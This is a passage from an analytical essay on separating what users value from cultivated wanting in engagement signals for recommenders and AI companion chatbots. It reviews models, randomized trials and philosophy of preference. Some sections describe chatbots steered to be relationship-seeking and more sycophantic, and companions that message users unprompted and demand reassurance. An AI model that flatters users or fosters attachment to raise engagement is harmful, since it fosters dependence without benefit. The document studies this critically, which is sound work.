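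The theorem also needs the assumption that β₂ is smaller than β₁ to identify the slower-fading effect as utility. In the version they analyse, impulse and utility enter the formula in the same way, so exchanging the two sets of tastes along with their decay rates would leave the predicted rate of visits unchanged, just as exchanging p and q leaves session lengths unchanged. The data can show that one effect fades quickly and the other slowly, but not which one is utility.

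### What the simulations showed

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data they generated from the model itself, with 1,000 items and ten features. They set the decay rates to β₁ = 4 for impulse and β₂ = 1 for utility, which give half-lives of about 1.2 and 4.9 days if time is measured in weeks. The method recovered the parameters more accurately with more data. When they made the two decay rates equal, the errors in the estimated tastes became very large, though the estimates of the decay rates and the baseline stayed reasonably accurate.

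They also compared the utility users would get from two recommenders. One ranked items by estimated utility alone, and the other by utility and moreishness combined, as a stand-in for engagement. The first achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. The second did well when people's two sets of tastes agreed but lost almost half the utility when those tastes conflicted even slightly.

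These results show that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes, but that it can require a lot of data. In the test that varied the decay rates, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, about a million sessions for one simulated user. Someone who visited ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar people into one "super user", but this requires the people to have similar tastes in both respects. Two users with the same viewing habits may differ in the way that matters, like the two users in the table above.

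### If wanting fades slowly

Agarwal and colleagues state that they "do not model long-term addictive behavior". A half-life calculation shows what would happen if someone applied their method to such behavior.

Suppose that the effect of value on a user's returns has a half-life of 7 days, and the effect of cultivated wanting has one of 60 days. Two weeks after a session, only 25% of the first effect remains, compared with 85% of the second. The chatbot has two kinds of conversation, with these average effects on later visits:

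| | Extra sessions through value | Extra sessions through wanting | Estimated "utility" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful conversation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Conversation ending in a teaser | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With enough data, the method would estimate both half-lives correctly. But it would label the 60-day effect as utility because that effect fades more slowly, so it would rank the teaser above the useful conversation. An operator who followed the ranking would be selecting content for the wanting it produced.

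The method also fails in a less extreme case. Suppose a brief impulse fades within a day, while value and cultivated wanting both have half-lives of 60 days. The model has only one slow component, which captures both value and wanting. Both kinds of conversation then get an estimated utility of 0.5, which is again the sum v + w.

We do not know how long cultivated wanting for a chatbot lasts. Sensitization to drugs can last for months or years, so without evidence about the product in question, it is unsafe to assume that the wanting fades quickly. A valuable experience may also affect return visits only briefly, or not at all. A chatbot that correctly answers someone's question about her taxes may have helped her a great deal and given her no reason to come back until next year.

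Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. But they cite other research that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, and argue that their method should therefore give better "directional" information than engagement does, at least in aggregate. This seems reasonable for a news site choosing between clickbait and proper reporting, where disappointed readers soon stop visiting. It is less reassuring for a companion app, because even if utility and retention are correlated across ordinary services, some users of a particular service may keep wanting it for a long time without valuing it.

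The timing of visits can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a football season or a new recommendation policy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the baseline μ vary over time to account for seasonal effects. This helps if the analyst knows the season, but it doesn't show whether a steady rise over four months came from growing value or growing wanting.

### What moves a rating

Ratings seem more promising than behaviour because people state a verdict, but that verdict can depend on what the system has just shown them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) documents how MovieLens, the film-recommendation site, collects ratings, and identifies the site's displayed prediction as a possible anchor, a number that pulls people's own answers towards it. If MovieLens predicts four stars, a user who would have given three may settle on three and a half. The site would then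 count her answer as evidence that the prediction was nearly right.

The documentation identifies this as a risk but doesn't measure it. It also notes that broad trends in ratings didn't change when the site removed a legend explaining what each number of stars meant. So a plausible anchor doesn't always have a visible effect, although the legend's removal is weak evidence about the effect of predictions that differ from film to film.

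There is more direct evidence for other influences. *An approach towards debiasing user ratings* (2016) reviews research showing that people who saw many positive reviews of a product were more likely to rate it highly, and that users tended to give higher scores on Amazon than on eBay. People who expect to like a product are also more likely to buy it, so those who would have disliked it seldom rate it. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people's earlier ratings influence their later ones, so a high rating tends to follow another high one. The influence weakens with the logarithm of the number of ratings in between. A cheerful or gloomy mood that lasted an evening could produce a similar pattern, and in either case the rating depends partly on something other than the film.

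This kind of distortion matters less for comparisons over time if it stays constant. Cultivated attachment is a bigger problem because it can grow with exposure, as it does if wanting explains the evening messages.

### What repeated ratings can still reveal

Randomized comparisons and repeated ratings can separate some of these influences. Suppose MovieLens hid its prediction from a random half of users. If those users gave a film 3.5 stars on average and the others gave it 3.8, displaying the prediction would have added 0.3 stars. Repeated ratings reduce the effect of passing moods. If moods typically shift a single rating by 0.8 stars, and are independent on different days, the average of 16 ratings would typically be off by only 0.2. But averaging doesn't reduce a distortion present on all 16 days, such as affection for a companion character.

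An operator could also ask a user to rate an old conversation again. Suppose she gave it two stars in her first month and now gives her latest conversations four. If she still gives the old one two, the newer conversations seem to suit her better by much the same standard. If she now gives it four, she has changed. She may have learned to appreciate something she had missed, or she may have grown fond of the chatbot and become more generous, and the new rating can't distinguish between these explanations. She might also remember her first rating and repeat it, so a long interval between the two would help.

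Repeated ratings are most informative when they move in the opposite direction from use. Suppose the chance of a session rises from 50% to 73% while the average rating falls from four stars to three. In the earlier notation, v + w has risen by 1 and v + m has fallen by 1, so w − m has risen by 2. To bound the change in value, we need only the fairly weak assumption that exposure did not make users rate more harshly, which means m did not fall. Then value fell by at least 1 and wanting rose by at least 2.

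This pattern could well occur, since participants' likeability ratings declined in the trial of relationship-seeking AI described in the next section. The assumption that m did not fall is also plausible for a service that makes people fond of it. But users may become stricter because they have tried better products or are tired of being asked for ratings, and an analyst would have to rule out both. When use and ratings rise together, as in the evening-message example, the same assumption gives only an upper limit on the growth of value.

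### Combining choices with ratings

Recent work on temptation uses the difference between choices and ratings more systematically. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe each item by its enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and its temptation, which is its immediate appeal. A user chooses the option with the highest choice score, and her rating depends on a feedback score:

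choice score = λ_C × enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × temptation

feedback score = λ_F × enrichment + (1 − λ_F) × temptation

The weights λ_C and λ_F lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues allow temptation to influence ratings, unlike an analyst who takes ratings at face value. They assume only that λ_F is greater than λ_C, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

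If the weights are known, the two scores determine both enrichment and temptation. Suppose a celebrity quiz has a choice score of 6 and a feedback score of 4, with λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.75. Then its enrichment must be 3 and its temptation 7. But assuming only that λ_F is greater than λ_C isn't enough to determine these values. With λ_C still at 0.25, setting λ_F to 1 gives an enrichment of 4, and setting it to 0.5 gives an enrichment of zero. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with the other unknowns, using data on many users and items and assuming that a few hidden features account for the differences between them.

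The user's alternatives also matter in their model. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The film was presumably just as enriching at home, but it had less competition on the flight. Estimating the model therefore requires further assumptions about what people do off the platform, including that a survey can establish how enriching those activities are on average.

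In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, a recommender that accounted for how tempting and enriching items were, and for users' alternatives, gave users more enrichment than four simpler ones. Among the simpler ones, recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings when users' alternatives were more tempting and less enriching than the platform. A cat video may be worth little, but it can keep someone away from online gambling, while it can also keep a student from preparing for her exam when the alternatives are more enriching. So even a correct estimate of how tempting an item is doesn't show whether it leaves the user worse off.

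Anwar and colleagues also ran a test based on 32 million MovieLens ratings. The data did not show which films the site had recommended or which ones people had then chosen, so they simulated this from the times when people entered their ratings. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* points out that those times show when someone rated a film, not when she watched it. Anwar and colleagues also set λ_F to 1, reasoning that people use MovieLens mainly to give feedback, so temptation should not affect their ratings. They then treated the resulting estimates as the truth about users and compared recommenders against them. Their recommender again did best, but this kind of test cannot check whether the ratings were free of temptation.

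### An attachment that raises both scores

The temptation model can detect some cultivated wanting from the gap between the choice score and the feedback score. If a chatbot adds teasers and changes nothing else, temptation rises, and with the weights above, this increase raises the choice score three times as much as the feedback score.

But the wanting explanation of the evening messages involved an attachment that raised returns and ratings equally. Suppose this attachment adds 2 to both scores without adding any enrichment. The model then has to find changes in enrichment and temptation that satisfy

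λ_C × change in enrichment + (1 − λ_C) × change in temptation = 2

λ_F × change in enrichment + (1 − λ_F) × change in temptation = 2

As long as the weights differ, the only solution is that enrichment and temptation each rose by 2, so knowing the exact weights would not help. The model would show the chatbot giving the user 2 units of enrichment that she never received. Its assumption fails here because the attachment affects her considered verdict as much as her choices, and in the model only a change in enrichment can do that.

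An analyst deciding whether to use one of these signals can start from the assumption it depends on:

| Signal | Assumption needed to infer value | How cultivated wanting can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | No content is very moreish, and all of it is about equally valuable | It keeps people watching or chatting after their interest has ended |
| Decision to visit | People visit deliberately and know what usually follows | A message brings them back before they have deliberated |
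| Timing of returns (Agarwal and colleagues) | Impulse fades faster than the effect of value | It lasts for months, so the model counts it as value |
| Ratings | Distortion is zero, or constant if only changes in value matter | Growing attachment makes people more generous |
| Choices and ratings together (Anwar and colleagues) | Ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do | Attachment raises both equally, so the model infers enrichment |

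## Experiments and measurements that add what the log lacks

Session lengths, returns and ratings come from ordinary use. Researchers can learn things that no log contains by deciding who gets a chatbot, taking it away for a month, or asking users questions that aren't part of the product. These methods also depend on assumptions, and no published study of a chatbot appears to have combined all three.

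### Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that bears most directly on cultivated wanting, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how hard the chatbot tried to befriend each person.

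Kirk and colleagues controlled how relationship-seeking the model was by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Written instructions would have been less reliable, because users can often override them in conversation. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking, which includes jokes, claims of emotion and signs of personal investment in the user. They multiplied the vector by a number λ and added the result to the activations. At λ = +1 the model was at its warmest, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each participant was assigned one of five values of λ. By the researchers' measure, the median AI model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the study's model at λ = 0.28.

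After each chat, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues used the first two ratings to measure liking. To measure wanting, they used what they call separation distress, which participants reported once a week by rating their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as engagingness fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the others. Separation distress rose over the same month by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. At the end, people who had used relationship-seeking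 models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher than the others did, after adjusting for their initial intentions (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46).

Kirk and colleagues found no corresponding benefit. Participants rated relationship-seeking models no more helpful than the others. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any benefit was probably very small. The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social ties, was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt somewhat better immediately after a chat with a relationship-seeking model, but this effect shrank over the month.

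A separate study gave 1,506 other people one session each and followed up about a month later. A single session with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship. This suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison can't establish it.

### Does the trial show wanting without liking?

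Averages can hide what happens to individuals, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person in the four-week trial. They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Chance alone could account for the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% (41.1% × 68.2%) would have shown both. The actual share is lower because people's liking and wanting tended to move in the same direction.

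The evidence therefore comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more falls into this cell. Given their odds ratio of 1.28, that means about 25% of people in the first group against 21% in the second. The gap is wider when the groups also differ in topic: about 27% of people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking model fell into this cell, against 18% of those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. That is one extra case for every 11 people. The first contrast is statistically fragile (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test), and the second is firmer (p = 0.002).

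The second contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but "liking less" here means less than at the start, when the model was new. Even in the twentieth session, people found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the alternative. The decline could resemble a good marriage, in which excitement fades while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues raise this comparison and answer that participants' sense of being understood also fell, and fell faster with relationship-seeking models. That makes a maturing friendship a less likely explanation.

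The measure of wanting is the weaker part because it records sadness about losing a week's conversations, whereas incentive salience is a pull towards something, often in response to a cue. Someone who had come to value the conversations would also be sad to lose them. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Self-report would also miss some cases of wanting, such as that of the cocaine users who pressed a button they called worthless.

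Participants' behaviour doesn't settle this. The sessions were scheduled and paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so coming back doesn't show that someone wanted to chat. But the schedule also kept most bored participants in the study (91% of those who started the chats finished), so the average rating couldn't rise simply because dissatisfied people had left.

The only behavioural test came at the end, when the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and let participants choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups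 did not differ significantly on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, so the test doesn't confirm the contrast in the self-reports.

Besides making the model friendlier, the steering vector made it more sycophantic as λ rose, so flattery may account for some of the effects. That hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to release such a model, because the trial is still good evidence that a relationship-seeking manner, with whatever flattery comes with it, makes people more attached and more interested in AI companions without helping them in the ways the researchers measured. The trial is weaker evidence that the extra attachment is wanting in the psychologists' sense.

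### Paying people to stay away

Withdrawal experiments provide another comparison missing from logs, between people who stop using a product and similar people who keep using it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) review several that they and their colleagues ran on social media. When people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, an index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a later experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05.

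If use had been improving these people's well-being, a month without it should have lowered the index. But the gains are small, and they are averages. A person can also value something that doesn't improve her mood, such as following the news from a war in the country where her parents live.

In another experiment, in 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their browser. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

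Since the payments were assigned by lottery, those 12 minutes can't reflect a lasting difference between keen and reluctant users. Lower use in the past caused lower use later, which Heckman called true state dependence. Users may still have valued the minutes they lost. Someone who values playing the piano might also play less two months after being paid to skip practice for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues accept that habit formation alone need not make people worse off, since it may reflect learning. The researchers needed another treatment to find out whether people wanted to use less.

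### What a demand for limits shows

A second lottery in the same experiment gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and users could not usually override it at once. The tool was optional, and 89% of those who had it used it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

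A usage limit only removes options. Someone who expects to stop at the right moment every evening gains nothing from it and loses the chance to stay on when there is a good reason to. So someone who pays for a limit must expect to feel a pull that she would prefer not to act on. Her choice to pay is evidence of unwanted wanting that returns and ratings don't provide.

Suppose a limit would shut off a user's chatbot at ten o'clock on 20 evenings. On 15 of them she would otherwise stay too long, costing her $0.50 each time. On the other five she would have a good reason to continue, and being shut out would cost her $1 each time. The limit saves her $7.50 and costs her $5, so it is worth $2.50 to her. Now suppose she wrongly believes that she would overstay on only five evenings. She estimates that the limit would save her $2.50 and cost her $5, so she turns it down. Her behaviour without the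 limit is the same in both cases.

A lack of demand for limits is not evidence that people value all their use. Some people don't ask for limits because they misjudge their own self-control, and this seems to be common. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original account of the experiment, found that people overlooked habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. In a survey before the experiment, about 42% of participants said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, yet nearly everyone offered the tool set a limit, though the surveys walked people through setting one, which probably raised that figure. A user may also refuse a limit because she needs the flexibility, or because her attachment to an AI companion makes the idea feel like a betrayal.

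Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to the results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use in their sample, or 48 minutes a day. The effect ranged from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate applies to volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements during the first year of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every platform. It is higher when the sample is weighted to resemble the US population.

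The 31% figure does not show that social media is bad for its users overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and cite estimates that a single platform provides Americans with at least $50 billion of value a year. The figure also does not show that the platforms caused the self-control problem, since people may bring weak self-control to an app as they do to food. To test whether a chatbot had produced the unwanted pull, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different versions of it, offer everyone the same limits, and see whether one group would pay more for them.

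### Assigned use and chosen use

OpenAI and MIT ran a 28-day trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, and to use text or one of two voices. None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

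The comparison of assigned groups shows the effect of the topic or the voice. The comparison of heavy and light users mixes the chatbot's effects with the reasons for heavy use, such as loneliness, which may well lead a person to talk to a chatbot for longer. The first result does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the trial had no group that spent the month without one.

In the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of participants who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). The shift depended on what participants had talked about. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% after personal conversations and from 24.9% to 34.4% after open-ended ones, but changed little after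 impersonal ones (from 20.2% to 19.0%).

The starting figures of 31.6% and 20.2% are a reason for caution, because random assignment would rarely produce so wide a gap if the groups were about equal in size. Shi and colleagues excluded most of the 2,539 people who enrolled, for missed tasks or surveys among other reasons, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. They adjusted for initial preferences, which deals with part of this problem.

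They also ran two experiments that separated what participants chose from what they got. Participants thought of a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. A lottery then gave them one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Only participants who had chosen the AI rated it clearly above the human. An automated assessment found the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference in ratings seems to come from the participants. A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot may therefore underestimate how much its willing users like it.

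In Shi and colleagues' study, 70.1% of people who had just talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Five minutes is very little time to cultivate a craving, so a better explanation is that people learned from the conversation, finding the AI much more supportive than they had expected. Kirk and colleagues' participants may likewise have become more interested in AI companions partly because they had found out what these companions were like. The same group's single-session study is some evidence against this, since one conversation had no detectable effect a month later, whereas Shi and colleagues asked immediately afterwards.

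Other trials include the missing comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. The design also included a check four weeks later on how much each group had continued voluntarily. Voluntary use after an assignment ends is a much better sign of how strongly an activity draws people back than attendance at paid sessions, although it still doesn't separate valuing from wanting.

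The choice of alternative matters as much as having one. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester students to two weeks of texting with a supportive chatbot, texting with another randomly chosen student, or writing a short journal entry. Texting with another student brought psychological benefits that texting with the chatbot did not. The value of a session, v, is relative to the user's next-best use of her time, so a chatbot might have a positive v for a student with nobody to text and a negative v for a student who has someone.

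Studies of chosen use can follow people for a year, far longer than trials of a few weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, but for their own reasons. If someone quits because she has made friends, her improved mood is weak evidence of how the chatbot affected her.

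### Switching off the cues

Removing a cue while keeping the product available tests how much of the product's use depends on that cue. With AI companions, switching off notifications would remove only some of the cues, because the conversation itself can contain others. The users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that sent messages unprompted and frequently expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

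None of the chatbot trials described above removed cues, but an operator could easily do so by skipping the evening message on randomly chosen nights. Suppose users with four months of exposure have a session on 73% of evenings with a message and 45% of evenings without one. The message then produces 28 extra sessions per 100 evenings. This difference doesn't show that wanting produced the extra sessions, since a reminder can also help people do what they value.

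The operator could also ask users the next day to rate the whole evening from 0 to 10, without mentioning the chatbot. Suppose evenings with a message average 6.1 and evenings without one average 6.4. The message has then lowered the average rating by 0.3 points while adding 0.28 sessions per evening. If it affects evenings only through those extra sessions, each one lowered its evening's rating by about 1.1 points (0.3 ÷ 0.28). If evenings with a message had been rated higher instead, the message would look like a welcome reminder.

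The calculation covers only the sessions that depend on the message, and a user's other sessions may be well worth having. It would also be misleading if the message annoyed people who then ignored it. Its main advantage is that people rate their evening, so a user who is reluctant to give her AI companion a low rating has less reason to inflate her rating of the evening.

### Forecasts made before exposure

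A person who has never used a chatbot can say how much she expects to use and enjoy it. The chatbot cannot yet have influenced her answer, whereas it may have influenced a rating she gives in her fourth month of use.

People are reasonably good at predicting how much they will like a single item. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared MovieLens members' guesses about films they had not seen with the ratings they gave later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders trained for the comparison. Adding a member's guess to all the information available to the recommenders cut the squared error by 26%. The recommenders matched or beat members' guesses on old films with many ratings.

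Such forecasts are hard to collect. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only 551 of the 26,020 guesses were followed by a usable rating. People also tend to watch films they expect to enjoy, so the comparison provides the least evidence about films they avoided.

People find it harder to predict how they will feel after months with a chatbot than after one evening with a film. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people mispredicted how their liking would change with repeated exposure, and cultivated wanting is a change of that kind. Forecasts about AI companions also seem to be consistently too low. Shi and colleagues' participants expected less support from the AI than they got, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that the experience often exceeds people's expectations.

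If a person uses a product more than she forecast, that means little unless she also forecast how much she would enjoy it. Suppose a woman expects to talk to a chatbot three evenings a week and to enjoy it at 6 out of 10. Three months later she talks to it six evenings a week. If her enjoyment is now 8, she has probably found something better than she expected. If it is 5, she is using it twice as much as she expected but enjoying it less, so wanting is the better explanation. Another possibility is that she lost a friend and has nobody else to talk to. A randomly assigned comparison group would show how often such things happen anyway.

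A person making a forecast also knows little about what she is judging. The woman who came to love lute music would never have predicted it, and she would be right to trust her present judgement over her earlier one. The next section covers which of a person's judgements should prevail.

### What dependence questionnaires add

Dependence questionnaires cover cravings, failed attempts to cut down, and conflict with the rest of life, none of which appear in a log. Recent evidence suggests these questionnaires miss much of what users mean by dependence.

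Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, but the group's answers to questions taken from existing scales did not indicate dependence. How often people used chatbots and how much their use had changed over time were better guides to self-described dependence, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.35.

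The scales may be missing something real, or the participants may mean something else by "dependence". Their accounts suggest the second explanation. They described dependence as constant use, a wish to save effort and a habit of handing over tasks, and they worried that their abilities were declining. A student who can no longer face an essay without a chatbot has a problem, but it may be a lost skill rather than a craving.

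Because the questionnaire scores correlate with frequency of use, they may add little to a log that already records it. The useful questions are those that two people with identical logs could answer differently, such as whether they have tried and failed to cut down, or whether they feel an urge to open the app when they know they won't enjoy it. Even these questions are better for comparing randomly assigned groups than for diagnosing individuals. A threshold borrowed from gambling research might be wrong for chatbots, but the same error would apply to both groups.

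### A recommended protocol

A randomised test scored on returns leaves value and wanting added together, and each of the measures above can fail on its own. They fail for different reasons, however, so it makes sense to combine them. For a feature such as the evening message, a study could proceed as follows:

1. **Before assignment**, ask people how much they expect to use the chatbot, how much they expect to enjoy it and how much use they would be content with. Record their well-being and their answers to the more useful dependence items.
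2. **Assign exposure at random.** One group gets the full product, another gets it without the suspect feature, and a third gets an alternative such as texting with a peer. Train each version of the chatbot only on its own group's data. Pay people for answering surveys and never for sessions, and keep surveying those who quit.
3. **Measure liking and wanting separately for three months.** Ask about enjoyment straight after a random sample of sessions. Ask about urges at random moments when people are doing something else. In the group that gets messages, skip some at random and ask about the evening on the following day.
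4. **Withdraw the chatbot.** First ask what people would pay for a usage limit, making the offer real for a few of them so that the answers have consequences. Then take the chatbot away from a random half of each chatbot group for a month, give it back without notifications, and count voluntary sessions.
5. **Ask for a later judgement.** Show people their own records and some saved conversations, and ask how much of their use they stand by.

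The researchers should write down beforehand what each explanation predicts:

| Measurement | If the feature increased value | If it increased wanting | What else could look like wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment and urges | Both rise, or enjoyment holds steady | Urges rise while enjoyment stays level or falls | Novelty wears off as attachment deepens |
| Price offered for a limit | About the same in both chatbot groups | Higher in the group with the feature | The feature makes people notice a problem they already had |
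| Rating of the evening | Higher when a message arrives | Lower when a message arrives | The message annoys people who ignore it |
| Use after the break | Recovers without notifications | Stays low until notifications resume | People have found something else to do |
| Later judgement | They stand by the extra use | They would rather have done without it | They are embarrassed by the total |

The enjoyment and urge questions test whether the pattern Kirk and colleagues found also appears when people choose for themselves when to use the AI. The row on use after the break deserves the least weight, because sensitization can last more than a month.

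The protocol can separate value from wanting in the evening-message example, where users gave four stars after four months of messages and v + w was +1. Suppose that after the month's break, these users re-rate their saved conversations from the fourth month at 2.5 stars. If the break has removed the rating distortion, the value of a session was −0.5, so wanting was 1.5 and the operator should stop the messages. If the users still give four stars, value was +1 and wanting was zero.

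This calculation assumes that real appreciation does not fade during a month away. The group that kept the chatbot can partly test this assumption by rating their old conversations at the same time. If some fondness for the chatbot survives the break, the true value is even lower than −0.5, so correcting for it would not make the messages look better. The correction would matter in the other case, where the fourth star might reflect that fondness.

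To reliably detect a difference like the one between 21% and 25% in Kirk and colleagues' trial, such a study would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, about twice as many as that trial had. This would be a serious expense for an outside researcher. A company with millions of users already runs the lotteries and could recruit that many people in a day.

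## Deciding which of the user's judgements count as value

Suppose researchers have run the whole protocol and know everything psychology could tell them about one user, Marta. Her chatbot reads Italian poems with her and also plays Enzo, a character who says he is fond of her. On Sunday she plans a week of poems and early nights, without Enzo. On Tuesday Enzo messages her and she talks to him until midnight. On Wednesday she is glad she did. The researchers know how strong her urge was on Tuesday and how much she enjoyed the conversation. They still have to decide whether Sunday's plan, Tuesday's choice or Wednesday's judgement shows what she values.

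In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others trust the later one because they think only someone in the moment properly appreciates the reward. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot resolve this disagreement. Asking Marta in advance which of her choices should prevail would only produce another choice made away from temptation, and one could then ask whether to trust that choice, and so on without end.

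Brain data would not decide the matter either. A scan might show that Tuesday's urge came from the dopamine system and owed little to expected pleasure. To conclude that the urge should not count, the researchers would also have to assume that pleasure or reflection matters and that an urge alone does not. Measuring Marta's happiness would settle the question only if happiness is what matters. Philosophers disagree about that, as Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) point out in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* Some think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, some think it consists of getting what one wants, and others think some things are worth having whether or not one wants them.

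Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a normative assumption of this kind cannot be inferred from behaviour. The working definition of valuing is one such assumption. It relies on informed reflection but does not specify when a person should reflect or what would make her informed.

### Judgements made at other times

Gruber and Köszegi judged smokers by their long-run preferences, a standard that would favour Marta's plan on Sunday. The best argument for it is that someone planning a week ahead can weigh a late conversation against the next day's tiredness without the pull of a reward minutes away. People who pay for limits on their own use seem to agree. But a plan can be worse than the impulse that overrides it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that always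 sided with considered judgement would have told Huck to hand Jim over.

A learner could instead rely on what the user thought before she used the chatbot. This standard works worst for people whose lives have since changed. A married man about to try a companion chatbot for fun may say he would never want to use it for more than ten minutes a week. Two years later his wife has died, and he talks to the chatbot most evenings. His earlier judgement was free of the chatbot's influence, but it was about his life as a married man.

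After a break from a product, a user still knows what it is like but no longer meets its cues every day, so her judgement of it may be more reliable then. But a break can also weaken a good judgement. A runner who has spent three months recovering from a broken ankle may no longer see the point of getting up at six to run, although she was right to value running and will value it again later. Wanting can also outlast the break, and the user's judgement may then still reflect it.

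### Endorsement and its history

Philosophers have often looked at how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of when the person holds them. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so when he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own. The other doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called the first man's wish about his own motives a second-order volition.

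On one view of valuing, a user values what she wants if she also wants that desire to move her. This view doesn't impose an outsider's idea of a good life, and it explains how someone can sensibly say that she keeps opening an app against her will. But Gary Watson objected that this second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked what gives it more authority than her other desires.

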